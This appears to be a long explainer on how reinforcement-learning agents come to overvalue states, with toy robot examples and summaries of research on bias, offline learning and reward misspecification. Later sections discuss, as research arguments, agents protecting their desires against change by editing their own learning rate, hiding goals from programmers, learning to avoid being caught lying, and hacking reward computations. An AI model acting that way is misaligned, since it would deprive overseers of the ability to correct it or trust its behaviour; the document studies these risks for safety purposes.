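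The number of actions also affects the estimate. In tests with many actions, *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) found that double Q-learning and one related method underestimated the true value, while the other existing methods overestimated it. The paper's own method came close, but only with a suitable setting, which changed with the number of actions.

Current algorithms still depend on countermeasures against overestimation. One algorithm in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) predicts a range of possible returns and discards the largest before learning from the rest. Its performance dropped substantially without this step. However, the usual countermeasures can leave an agent undervaluing what it should pursue.

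### Estimates that raise one another

An agent can come to expect large rewards where it has never received any. Suppose the robot judges rooms only by their lamps, at w per lamp. A hallway with one lamp has an estimate of w, and the room beyond it, with two lamps, has an estimate of 2w. There is no reward anywhere, so both true values are 0. If the robot updates its estimate only when it walks from the hallway into the room, each update gives:

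w ← w + α (0 + γ × 2w − w) = w × [ 1 + α(2γ − 1) ]

With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, each update multiplies w by 1.08. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 2.2 after ten updates and about 2,200 after a hundred. Each update moves the hallway's estimate towards the discounted estimate for the room, but the same weight determines both, so the room's estimate rises by twice as much and the next error is larger. Josiah Hanna, who teaches at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses the same example in his lectures with w starting at 10 and γ at 0.99, so the first update raises w to 10.98.

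The growth would stop if the robot also updated its estimate when it left the second room. Suppose the episode ends there with a reward of 0. The error in that update is 0 − 2w, and because the feature is 2, w falls by α × 2 × 2w, or 40% of its size. One update in the hallway followed by one in the room multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, so repeating the pair shrinks the estimates towards 0.

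An agent may well lack such experience if it learns *off-policy*, meaning that it learns about one policy from actions chosen by another, or if it learns from a fixed set of data. The growth also requires bootstrapping and estimates that share weights. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad", and Hanna points out that removing any one of the three fixes the example. But off-policy learning lets an agent reuse old experience, bootstrapping lets it learn before an episode ends, and shared weights let it value new states. Q-learning with a neural network normally combines all three, and Hanna notes that it has no general guarantee of stability.

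If w starts below 0, it grows just as fast in the negative direction, and if it starts at 0, it stays there. So bootstrapping with shared weights amplifies an error but does not determine its sign. Taking the maximum over noisy estimates can produce the initial positive error.

The two causes can be hard to tell apart in practice. When DQN's estimates rose out of control in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this to the maximum, because Double DQN was far more stable even though it also had all three elements of the deadly triad. The shared weights may also have contributed, since Double DQN's smaller initial error gives them less to amplify.

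### A plan that no available policy can carry out

An agent that stores its value estimates in a table can combine any action in one state with any action in another. When estimates share weights, some combinations may be impossible. Q-learning still updates its estimates as if the agent will take the highest-valued action in every state, so the agent can assign value to a plan it cannot carry out.

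Suppose a route passes through two junctions and continues whichever way the robot turns. Turning left at the first brings a reward of 5, and so does turning right at the second. The other turns bring no reward, and future rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). The robot has a separate weight for the value of each junction, but both junctions share a single weight for how much better left is than right. It therefore turns the same way at both, whatever its weights are, and cannot collect more than 5.

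The robot can still learn to value the route at 10. When it trains on experience from the second junction, its weights shift to favour right, and it learns a value of 5 for the passage that leads there. When it then trains on the first junction, its weights shift to favour left. It adds the 5 for turning left to the 5 it has stored for the passage, and learns a value of 10 for the start of the route. The robot calculated each value using the turn that looked best at the time, but no single set of weights favours both turns. If it can choose between this route and a door with a reward of 6, it takes the route, turns left twice and receives 5.

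Someone might similarly look forward to a holiday because they imagine getting up at dawn to climb mountains and staying in bars until three. They may be right about how much they would enjoy each, but they will not do both.

Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier identified this error in 2018 and called it *delusional bias*. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) retells their original example, in which the best policy that the agent's estimates could express was worth 0.5. Q-learning settled on a policy worth only 0.3, because its updates relied on combinations of choices that no policy available to it could make. The error can also make the estimates grow without limit, or make the agent switch back and forth between policies.

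To prevent this, Lu and colleagues proposed that the agent keep several sets of estimates, each with a record of the choices it assumes, so that each update uses only choices compatible with the earlier ones in its set. This removes the bias but takes too much computation for large tasks. Su and colleagues instead penalized the network during training whenever it ranked another action above the one an earlier update had assumed.

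The penalty improved scores in a variety of Atari games, sometimes dramatically. It also helped double Q-learning, which suggests that delusional bias is a separate problem from noise in the maximum. Double Q-learning can use its second table to check whether turning left is really worth 5, but not whether the agent can turn left here and right at the next junction. The evidence is indirect, because a higher score does not show how far any particular estimate was too high.

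### A reward that is no longer there

An estimate can also be correct when the agent learns it and become wrong later. Suppose the robot has visited the charger room many times and values it at 10. Then someone removes the charger. The true value of the room drops to 0, and the robot overvalues it by 10 although nothing in the robot has changed.

When the robot steps from the corridor into the room, the reward is 0 and the estimate for the room is 10, just as before, so the temporal-difference error is 0 and the estimate for the corridor stays at 10. One step later, the expected reward does not arrive, and with α at 0.5, the estimate for the room falls to 5. The estimate for the corridor falls only when the robot next enters the room, and then only to 7.5. Estimates for states further back take longer to fall, because each update uses the estimate for the next state.

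How long an estimate stays too high after rewards fall depends largely on the step size. An agent that uses a step size of 1/n, where n is the number of visits so far, gives all its past visits equal weight. If it received 10 on each of its first hundred visits, it needs another hundred without reward before its estimate falls to 5. This step size suits a room whose rewards vary at random around a fixed average, since a single low reward has little effect on the estimate. But it also means the estimate adjusts slowly when the average changes.

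Stored experience can also keep an estimate high after the reward is gone. The DQN agents that van Hasselt and colleagues tested stored their last million transitions and learned from random samples of them. In a game whose rules never change, old transitions are as informative as new ones. But suppose the robot's charger disappears when the memory is full, and the robot visits the room as often as before. After 100,000 new transitions, nine-tenths of the visits in memory still record a reward of 10. The average recorded reward is therefore 9, and training pulls the estimate towards 9 even though every visit since the charger disappeared has brought nothing.

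Van Hasselt and colleagues mention change over time as another source of errors that can become overestimates when the maximum is taken. If the rewards in several rooms go up and down, some of the robot's outdated estimates will be too high and others too low. The robot will tend to choose a room whose reward has fallen since it last updated its estimate, because that estimate is still high.

This is perhaps the most familiar of these errors in people. Someone goes back to a restaurant they loved and finds that the cook has left. They judged the food correctly when they ate it, and they have returned to the same restaurant. The robot's estimate also summarized its experience accurately, and a model-free agent cannot revise its estimate without new experience. A model-based agent could lower its estimate before setting out if it learned that the charger had been removed. Psychologists look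 for the same difference in rats by spoiling a food that the animals have learned to work for.

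## When disappointment corrects the estimate and when it does not

An agent that keeps learning tends to correct an overvaluation by acting on it. The robot that credited the lamp with the charger's reward values the lamp room at 8 and the charger room at 2, when their true values are 0 and 10. It goes to the lamp room, expecting 8, and receives nothing. The lamp feature is 2, so with a lamp weight of w and a step size of 0.05, each visit changes the weight by:

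0.05 × (0 − 2w) × 2 = −0.2w

Each visit therefore multiplies the estimate by 0.8. After six visits it is 2.10, and the robot still prefers the lamp. After the seventh it is 1.68, so on the next run the robot tries the charger room. It receives a reward of 10 there, and its estimate for that room rises to 2.4, then towards 10 over many more visits. The estimate for the lamp room stays 1.68 too high because the robot has stopped going there, but this error does no harm.

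### The hot stove effect

During those seven visits, the estimate for the charger room was 8 too low and did not change. The robot corrected it only because the estimate for the lamp room fell below it. If the lamp room gave a reward of 3 instead, its estimate would sink from 8 towards 3 and never fall below the charger room's estimate of 2, so the robot would keep going to the lamp room. It would learn the right value for that room but never find out that the charger room gives 10.

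Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this kind of bias the "hot stove effect". The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on one again, even a cold one. An agent that repeats what has worked soon discovers when an option it keeps choosing is worse than it thought. But it collects little evidence about options that started badly, so it may never discover that one of them is better than its early results suggested.

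The effect works against risky options as well as new ones. Suppose one door always gives a reward of 4, and another gives 10 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 5. The robot starts with correct estimates for both, and α is 0.5. If the risky door gives 0 on the first try, its estimate falls to 2.5 and the robot never opens it again. If it gives 10, the robot keeps opening it until the estimate falls below 4. Two zeros in a row are always enough to cause this, and they eventually occur, so the robot ends up at the door with the lower average reward.

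With a step size of 0.05, it would take five zeros in a row at the start to drive the robot away. But slower learning also prolongs real mistakes. The robot stopped going to the lamp after seven visits, and with a step size of 0.1 it would have stopped after three. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off in people and organizations. Slower or less precise learning makes them more willing to try risky and new things, but also more likely to persist with poor ones.

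Occasional random choices lead a learner to try neglected options again, but they may not remove the bias. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even when a learner continues to sample a bad-looking option, but less often. He also shows that most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability will underestimate an option's expected value.

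Mistaken pursuits should therefore be brief, while missed opportunities should be common. If an agent keeps pursuing something worthless, either disappointment is not correcting its value estimate or something is reversing the correction.

### Learning without new experience

The agent may have stopped learning. Developers often freeze an agent's weights after training. The robot would then still estimate 8 on its hundredth visit to the lamp room. An agent whose state includes a memory of recent visits might still move on, if it learned during training to leave rooms it finds empty. The robot has no such memory, because its state includes only the room it is in.

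In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns without acting, from a fixed set of recorded experience. This is useful in tasks such as industrial control, where trial and error can be costly. But a Q-learning update may depend on the value of an action that the records do not contain, so the agent has to guess that value from other cases. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018).

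One of their examples, with two states and two actions, works like a hand pump. Pushing the handle down when it is up brings a reward of 1. Lifting it brings no reward, but the agent has to lift it before it can pump again. The records contain one push and one lift, both correct. A method that estimates each action's value from its recorded examples has only one example of each, so it gives each action the same value in both states. With γ at 0.9, the values are 5.26 for pushing and 4.74 for lifting. Both are right for the situations in the records, but they lead the agent to prefer pushing even when the handle is already down.

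Fujimoto and colleagues ran their main experiments on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, using DDPG, an algorithm with a separate policy and critic. One DDPG agent acted for a million steps, and a second learned from its records without acting. In one version, the two trained side by side on identical data. The second agent did much worse in all five runs, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. The agents differed only in their initial weights and in which of them chose the actions.

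In another version, the million steps came from an expert. The second agent soon began to take actions the expert had not taken, its estimates rapidly diverged, and it failed to learn. When the first agent added a lot of random noise to its actions to make the data more varied, the second agent's estimates were still highly unstable.

Extrapolation can err in either direction, but Fujimoto and colleagues point out that here too, taking the maximum favours overestimates. An agent that can act will try the overvalued action and find out what it brings, which an agent with a fixed set of data cannot do. The problem disappears if the data cover enough of the task. In two small tasks, for example, DDPG learned successfully from just 5,000 random steps.

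For larger tasks, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ, an algorithm that keeps the agent close to the recorded actions. A generative model proposes actions like those in the records, the algorithm adjusts each one slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. In every task, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had gathered the data. When they allowed larger adjustments to an expert's actions, performance dropped and the estimates became less stable, which supports their explanation. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) likewise found that, on several Atari games, the strongest offline algorithms had stable value estimates.

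*Conservative Q-learning*, which dates from 2020, lowers the estimates themselves. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it penalizes high values for actions that the data do not support. In simplified form, training tries to reduce this penalty along with the usual error:

penalty = c × (average estimate for proposed actions − average estimate for recorded actions)

The proposed actions include random ones and ones the current policy favours. The weight c is often between 1 and 10, and if it is too large the agent becomes "uselessly pessimistic". *RankQ* (2026) notes that nothing limits how far the penalty can push an estimate down, and describes a later variant, Cal-QL, that keeps the estimates of potentially good actions from being lowered too far. Pessimism can thus replace a lasting overestimate with a lasting underestimate. An offline agent cannot discover that it has undervalued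 an action, and if it later starts to act, the low estimate may keep it from trying that action.

*SMAC* (2026) calls errors in value estimates the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. These errors can arise even when the data has no gaps. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested Q-learning on data that covered the task evenly, so Q-learning needed no pessimism. The estimates still had large errors in long tasks, because each update copies part of the error in the estimate for the next state.

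Adding up the rewards over several steps before using an estimate reduces the number of times one estimate is copied into another, but the recorded steps may include bad actions. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) compared one-step and multi-step updates on a combination-lock task whose true values are known exactly. One-step updates accumulated error as the task grew longer, while multi-step updates failed when the data included bad actions. The paper's proposed method had the lowest error.

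### Rewards that never come due

An agent can also act, keep learning, and never test its estimate because it does not reach the object. Suppose someone locks the lamp room. The robot, which now keeps a separate estimate for each door, tries the lamp's door and stays in the corridor. It receives 0, and the highest estimate in its next state is the same 8 that made it try the door. The update is:

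Q ← Q + α(0 + γQ − Q) = Q × [1 − α(1 − γ)]

With α at 0.05 and γ at 0.9, each attempt lowers the estimate by half a percent, so the estimate takes 277 attempts to fall below 2. If γ is 1, the estimate never falls, because the expected reward is the same after each attempt as before it, which makes the temporal-difference error 0.

A loop without reward has the same effect. The Bellman equations have a single solution if γ is below 1 or if every episode is sure to end. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show what can happen otherwise. In their example, one action leads to a state with a true value of 1, and the other leads to a state that returns to itself forever without reward. If the agent does not discount the loop, its Bellman equation is:

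V(loop) = 0 + V(loop)

If a loop gives no reward and future value is not discounted, the equation for its value is V = 0 + V, which any number satisfies. The true value is 0, but an agent that starts with an estimate of 2 chooses the loop. Its temporal-difference error there is always 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, so it can go round forever without any disappointment to correct the estimate.

Xuan and colleagues found that several published methods allowed such loops. They proved that the solution is unique if γ is below 1, or if the values in every such loop are set to 0. But discounting can take a long time to correct the error. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.05, the estimate takes 1,386 steps to fall from 2 to 1.

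Some planners pursue targets that they can never reach. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied agents that get their target states from a learned generator. In one test, the agent had to collect a sword and a shield before meeting a monster, and could not put either down. About 3% of the targets were impossible states. Another 5% or so were real states that the agent could not reach from its current state, such as one without the sword when it had already picked the sword up.

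An agent can expect a great deal from a target that it cannot reach. Since it never arrives, it never receives a reward that could correct its estimate. More practice does not help if the agent learns only from targets that it has reached. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a separate evaluator that also learns from imagined targets and from states in other episodes. The evaluator learns how many steps away a target is by adding one to its estimate for the next state. For a target that the agent never reaches, the estimated distance keeps growing, so the agent can learn to reject it. Agents with the evaluator chose fewer impossible targets and did better on new tasks.

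### When other experience restores the estimate

An occasional reward can undo part of a correction and prolong the mistake. Suppose the lamp room gives a reward of 10 on one visit in ten, at random, so that its true value is 1. The robot again starts with estimates of 8 and 2. An unrewarded visit multiplies the lamp estimate by 0.8, and a rewarded visit does the same and then adds 2. At least one reward in the first seven visits, which has a 52% chance of happening, is enough to keep the estimate above 2 and bring the robot back for an eighth. The mistake is not permanent in this example, because eight unrewarded visits in a row always bring the estimate below 2.

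Training on other situations can have a similar effect when estimates share weights. If the robot returns to a room with both a lamp and a charger after each visit to the lamp room, the reward there raises the lamp weight again. In the first pair of visits, the lamp estimate falls to 6.4 and then rises to 6.72. The robot needs twelve visits to the lamp room, instead of seven, before it prefers the charger.

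It does get there, because weights of 0 and 10 fit both kinds of room. But suppose the robot alternates between the lamp room and a room in another building, where a lamp stands beside a source of reward that the robot cannot perceive. The two rooms look the same to the robot but give rewards of 0 and 10. The estimate for a lamp settles into a cycle, falling to 4.44 after each disappointment and rising to 5.56 after each reward. The estimate never falls below 2, so the robot goes to the lamp whenever it has to choose between the original two rooms.

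*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) studies how bootstrapping interferes with "corrective feedback", the process by which an agent tries an overvalued action, sees what it is worth and lowers its estimate. This process works well when every action brings its full reward at once. With bootstrapping, the agent learns from another of its own estimates, which may also be wrong. When it is, repeating the action does not correct the error.

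In their example, the agent makes two choices in a row on a branching path and receives a reward only at the end. It passes through the start on every run but reaches any particular end much less often, so it keeps updating its estimate for the start from poorly learned estimates of later states. Because the estimates share weights, these updates can also spoil estimates that were already right. In experiments on small tasks, Kumar and colleagues gave the algorithm every possible transition, so missing data could not explain the errors. The error still tended to grow for long periods in the states that the policy visited most.

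Their remedy gives more weight to updates whose targets are likely to be accurate. On a set of ten robot tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher than that of SAC, a standard algorithm. Disappointment can thus fail to correct an agent that is still learning and has all the relevant experience, because the agent gives parts of that experience the wrong weight.

In people and animals, a prediction may help produce the feeling that should test it. Byrnes gives the example of a fear of spiders in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. If the thought of a spider makes someone's heart race, a harmless garden spider will too, and the reaction seems to confirm the fear. He suggests that thousands of encounters may not change the fear without carefully designed exposure therapy. David Redish's model of addiction describes a comparable failure, in which every dose of a drug produces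 a positive prediction error, however high the estimate already is.

### Avoiding experiences that would change the agent

An agent that can predict how an experience would change its desires may avoid the experience for that reason. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". In the hot stove effect, the cat avoids stove lids because it expects them to hurt, whereas someone may avoid cigarettes because they expect to find them rewarding and then want more.

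The lamp robot could not do this, because it has no model of its own learning. The agent must also be able to know that something would bring reward without coming to want it. In the brain-like systems Byrnes has in mind, which nobody has built yet, learning a fact changes the agent's model of the world, but only reward changes its desires. Learning that cigarettes are pleasant would not by itself make such an agent want one.

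Byrnes argues that such an agent will usually try to protect its desires if they concern the distant future. It can expect to act later on whatever desires it has then, and if those have changed, it will probably do less to bring about the future it wants now. He imagines a man partway through a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. The man refuses, however pleasant it would be, because he wants the campaign to succeed. The same reasoning applies to many other goals, which is why AI safety researchers call it an argument from *instrumental convergence*.

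An agent that had come to want lamps for their own sake might avoid the charger room if it foresaw that a visit would weaken that desire. If it had access to its own code, it might also protect the desire more directly by lowering the step size of the process that updates its desires, which would be far easier than brain surgery would be for a person. An agent that wanted only reward would have no such reason to resist learning that the charger room yields more reward than the lamp room.

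A designer would welcome this if it keeps good desires from being corrupted, but it is dangerous if it prevents bad ones from being corrected. Byrnes sees a broader trade-off, since desires that keep adapting to the reward will also adapt to its flaws.

Byrnes considers the argument "merely a very strong default", because an agent may have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek a change. People distrust brainwashing, and some radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. Yet many people are glad of how their desires have changed over the decades and think of themselves as older and wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic would call this rationalization, since these people had no choice. An agent might likewise want to keep its current desires but be unable to.

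## How an overvalued state differs from a wrongly specified reward

In the examples so far, the reward was correct and the agent's estimates were wrong. The designer wanted the robot to charge its battery, and charging brought a reward of 10. But a designer can also reward the wrong thing. A robot that receives 10 for visiting lamps will go to the lamp room even though its estimates are accurate. An observer who sees only where it goes cannot tell it from a robot that overvalues lamps.

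A reward is misspecified when the agent receives a different reward for an outcome than the designer intended, while a state is overvalued when the agent's value estimate exceeds the return that follows. The Bellman equation defines the correct value estimates for any reward function, including a misspecified one, so accurate estimates are not evidence that the reward is right.

Some differences between the intended reward and the actual one are harmless. If the designer doubles every reward, every return doubles too, so the same behaviour still earns the highest return. A wrongly specified reward causes trouble when it gives a different behaviour the highest return.

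### Four combinations

Suppose the designer detects charging with a light sensor, because the charger has an indicator light. If the sensor works as planned, the robot receives 10 in the charger room and 0 in the lamp room. If the indicator is broken and the lamp sets off the sensor, the rewards are the other way round. The robot's estimates may be right or wrong in either case:

| Reward | Estimates | Reward for charger / lamp | Estimate for charger / lamp | The robot chooses | It expects | It receives |
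|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accurate | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | Charger | 10 | 10 |
| Correct | Wrong | 10 / 0 | 3 / 8 | Lamp | 8 | 0 |
| Misspecified | Accurate | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | Lamp | 10 | 10 |
| Misspecified | Wrong | 0 / 10 | 8 / 3 | Charger | 8 | 0 |

When the robot overvalues the lamp but the reward is correct, worse results than it predicted eventually send it to the charger, as before. But if the reward is misspecified and the estimates are accurate, the results match its predictions, so the temporal-difference error is 0. With a separate estimate for each room and a step size of 0.5, a lamp estimate that started at 4 would have risen to 7, 8.5 and 9.25 over the first three visits, so more training strengthens the robot's pursuit of lamps.

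In the last row, the two errors cancel at first. The robot goes to the charger, as the designer wants, although it receives no reward there. After two visits, its estimate for the charger room has fallen from 8 to 2, so it tries the lamp room instead. The reward of 10 there raises its estimate for the lamp room from 3 to 6.5, and the robot keeps going back. Its estimates are now more accurate, but it no longer does what the designer wants.

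The errors can also cancel for much longer. Suppose the charger room gives 10 as intended, but a sensor fault makes the lamp room give 30. The robot has never entered the lamp room and values it at 0, so it keeps charging and never discovers the higher reward. A single random visit would raise its estimate for the lamp room to 15, and it would then prefer that room. The hot stove effect usually reduces the reward an agent gets, but here it keeps the robot from acting on a mistake in the reward function.

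### Telling the cases apart

The most direct test is to compare the agent's estimate with the reward that follows, allowing for rewards that come late or vary from visit to visit. A robot overvalues the lamp room if it expects 8 there and gets nothing on average. If it expects 10 and gets 10, its estimate is accurate, so if the designer did not want it there, the reward must be wrongly specified. Reaching that conclusion requires knowing what the designer wants. In the table, the robot that rightly charges and the robot that wrongly visits lamps both expect 10 and receive 10, so their learning algorithms cannot distinguish the two cases.

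If a designer lets training continue, a preference that comes from overvaluation should fade, while one that comes from the reward should persist or grow. But some overvaluations persist too, as when the robot keeps trying a locked door, so a lasting preference does not prove that the reward is wrong.

Changing the reward also helps distinguish the two cases. If the robot was accurately pursuing lamps under a faulty sensor, repairing the sensor makes lamps yield less reward than it estimated. Its lamp estimate then falls toward 0 but never below it. Since its estimate for the charger room is also 0, the robot may still need a random visit there to discover the charger's reward. That visit raises the charger room's estimate to 5. If the robot was instead overvaluing lamps under a correct reward, the designer has no reward error to repair. Even raising the charger's reward from 10 to 100 would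 have no effect until the robot next went there.

Researchers routinely use this last method, which Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop" in *The technical alignment problem*, part of a series on the safety of brain-like AI that he last revised in January 2026. They train an agent, see what it does, and if it doesn't do what they intended, they change the reward or the training environment and try again. One program, for instance, learned to survive in Tetris by pausing the game forever. Byrnes expects the loop to stop working once an agent plans well enough to foresee that its programmers may change it. Such an agent could hide its goal, so the programmers would see no reason to change anything.

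### Outer and inner alignment

AI safety researchers have terms for the absence of each error. Byrnes uses *outer alignment* to mean that the reward function's rewards match what the designer wants, and *inner alignment* to mean that the learned value function's estimate of a plan matches the reward the plan would eventually bring. A robot that accurately pursues misspecified rewards is only inner-aligned, while one that overvalues lamps under a correct reward is only outer-aligned. A robot whose two errors cancel is neither, even while it does what its designer wants.

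Byrnes took the terms *outer alignment* and *inner alignment* from the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which used them for a somewhat different situation where one search process produces another, as evolution produced human minds. He notes that researchers also call outer alignment failures *specification gaming* and inner alignment failures *goal misgeneralisation*, although experiments on goal misgeneralisation often involve agents whose behaviour does not depend directly on a value estimate.

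He expects both outer and inner alignment to be hard. Outer alignment is hard because nobody knows how to write code that computes a reward from an intention such as "tell me the right answer" when the programmer does not know the answer. Researchers therefore reward something they can compute, such as winning a debate. They may also add a reward for curiosity to make an agent more capable, and the agent may then put satisfying its curiosity ahead of things people care about more.

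Inner misalignment can arise because many value functions fit the same history of rewards. An agent that receives a negative reward whenever someone catches it lying may learn to avoid lying, or only to avoid being caught. The rewards were ambiguous in the same way for the robot that trained in rooms with both a lamp and a charger. Byrnes thinks the problem will be worst for the most capable agents, because they will think of plans unlike any that have brought them reward before, and their value functions will have to judge those plans by how parts of them resemble old ones.

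Accurate value estimates can also cause problems. If an agent could break into the computer that calculates its reward and set the reward as high as it liked, completely accurate estimates would make this plan extremely attractive, and the agent would carry it out. But if its estimates were not completely accurate, the agent would by definition be inner-misaligned. Byrnes resolves this dilemma by judging each change to the estimates by the designer's intention instead of the reward. Correctly raising the estimate for breaking in is therefore a bad change in his view, even though it improves inner alignment. Similarly, the designer of the robot that has never seen the faulty lamp room would prefer that it keep its false estimate of 0.

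### Fitting desires to the reward too closely, or not closely enough

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes applies this point to the whole of training. Fitting an agent's desires more closely to the reward removes errors in its value estimates, but if the reward function is flawed, it also makes the agent more likely to exploit the flaws. For example, if the reward depends on people giving positive feedback, an agent with rough estimates may value being helpful because that has usually brought good feedback. With better estimates, it may find that kidnapping people's families would also bring good feedback. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting and describes training as pushing agents towards it.

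Byrnes thinks it would be too crude to simply stop adjusting an agent's desires after a set time while it goes on learning facts about the world. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early can help because a model tends to learn the real pattern before the noise, but he doubts that an agent would first learn the desire its designer intended. "Don't be misleading" seems no simpler to him than "don't get caught being misleading". He expects an agent to learn the second sooner because it can observe people getting annoyed, in which case stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

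Byrnes finds it more promising to block only some adjustments, and suggests that human compassion works this way. He would refuse to vaporize a planet of happy aliens for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever know. In his account, the brain learns what other people's feelings are like when those people are present, and stops updating this model when they are absent. People therefore don't gradually learn that they can harm absent friends without consequences for themselves. An AI system that receives reward only for its visible behaviour has no such protection, because each time it breaks a rule unnoticed and benefits, it becomes more likely to do so again. This account of compassion is a hypothesis about the brain, and Byrnes says it is oversimplified.

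Byrnes sees two possible problems if the adjustment stops too soon. The smaller one is *path-dependence*, meaning that what the agent ends up wanting depends on which desires it happened to acquire first, and perhaps even on the random numbers used in training. An agent that fully maximizes its reward is at least easier to reason about, since people can look at the reward function and ask which strategies would earn a high reward.

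Byrnes calls the larger problem *concept extrapolation*. Suppose that programmers find the concept of "human flourishing" in an agent's model of the world, make it strongly desirable and prevent that desirability from changing. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, and it will shift as the agent learns. New technology may also offer the agent an action that fits some of these associations very well and others badly. A person would think about the action from different angles and keep checking how they felt about it. The agent would have no human feelings to check, and Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find surprisingly blatant.

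One reader of the post objected that language models such as Claude Opus can already use moral intuitions from training to reason about fairly unfamiliar cases, and that much of human morality comes from culture instead of instinct. Byrnes had replied to a similar point in a footnote, saying that cases that seem strange to us, such as those in science fiction, are well represented in a language model's training text. He also limits his argument to agents that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning, and thinks that language models get theirs overwhelmingly from imitating human writing.

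Researchers disagree about how badly an under-sculpted agent would behave. Some expect it to wipe out humanity, while others expect philosophical errors or a future that is good but worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the more drastic outcomes but admits he has no crisp argument for this. He describes the choice between the two risks as a choice between bad options.

### When the reward already contains value

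A reward function can also be wrong because it counts value as reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly concludes that she enjoys them, it will cook vegetables more often when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

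Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error *conflation*, and define it as training an agent on a reward that mixes in some value:

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V⋆

Here r is the reward that expresses what the person wants for its own sake, V⋆ is the value under the best policy, and r̂ is the reward the agent trains on. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. Scaling r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant to it makes no difference.

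The main example has three states. In the *common state*, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on has a small probability ε of reaching the *instrumental goal* at each step. The reward there is −1, and the agent can stay or move to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

When ε is 0.01 and M is 100, an agent that always moves averages 100 steps in the common state for every one step at each goal. It collects a total reward of 99 every 102 steps, an average of 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets −1 on every step, the worst possible average.

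Because the task never ends and has no discounting, Marklund and colleagues measure value by how much future rewards exceed the best average reward. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 97.06 and the terminal goal 99.03. The instrumental goal is worth almost as much because it is one step from the terminal goal.

With β at 0.05, the agent's rewards in the three states become 0, 3.90 and 99.95. Staying at the instrumental goal brings 3.90 per step, compared with an average of 1.02 for going round all three states. The agent therefore does best by staying there forever, although the person's own reward there is −1. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 has the same result.

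The paper's main theorem generalizes this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, every policy that maximizes r̂ gets an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. An ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β² are sufficient for the proof. When β is 0.05, this bound on M is 3,600, but the calculation above shows that an M of 100 can be enough.

"Slight" refers to the weight β, and the resulting error in the reward can be large. In the calculation, the reward at the instrumental goal rises from −1 to 3.90, an increase almost five times the size of the original penalty. Value sums many future rewards, so even a small share of it can outweigh the reward for a single step.

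Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make a task vulnerable. There must be states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and states with high value but well below average reward that it can visit often. The first condition fails if the agent can leave the common state after a single step. A full loop then takes three steps and averages 33 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal would get the agent only 0.70 per step, so the same 5% conflation does no harm. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version for later work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real reward functions.

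### How value gets into a learned reward

Designers often train a reward function on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also look at where a clip ends. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. Two clips in which it does not reach the treasure both have a total reward of 0, so the method assumes that people are indifferent between them. But they would prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure.

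Marklund and colleagues work out what happens if people judge a clip by its total reward plus the value of its final state. If each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, both clips earn that state's reward, so the choice depends only on the values of the states they lead to. The method attributes the whole difference in value to reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, an M of just 1.02 is then enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

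The proof does not require the person's value estimates to be correct. If someone overvalues a state, the learned reward contains the same error and is therefore misspecified. The person could correct the estimate after being disappointed, but an agent trained on the learned reward receives exactly the reward it expects.

The best evidence that this happens comes from Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on learned rewards in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, one agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. It could collect the learned reward there repeatedly, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game. In a later version of their paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add that a video of this agent shows the learned reward rising as it climbs, which suggests conflation. In Private Eye, another agent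 moved left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes jumped and missed, so its learned reward may also have favoured near misses, which would be a separate error.

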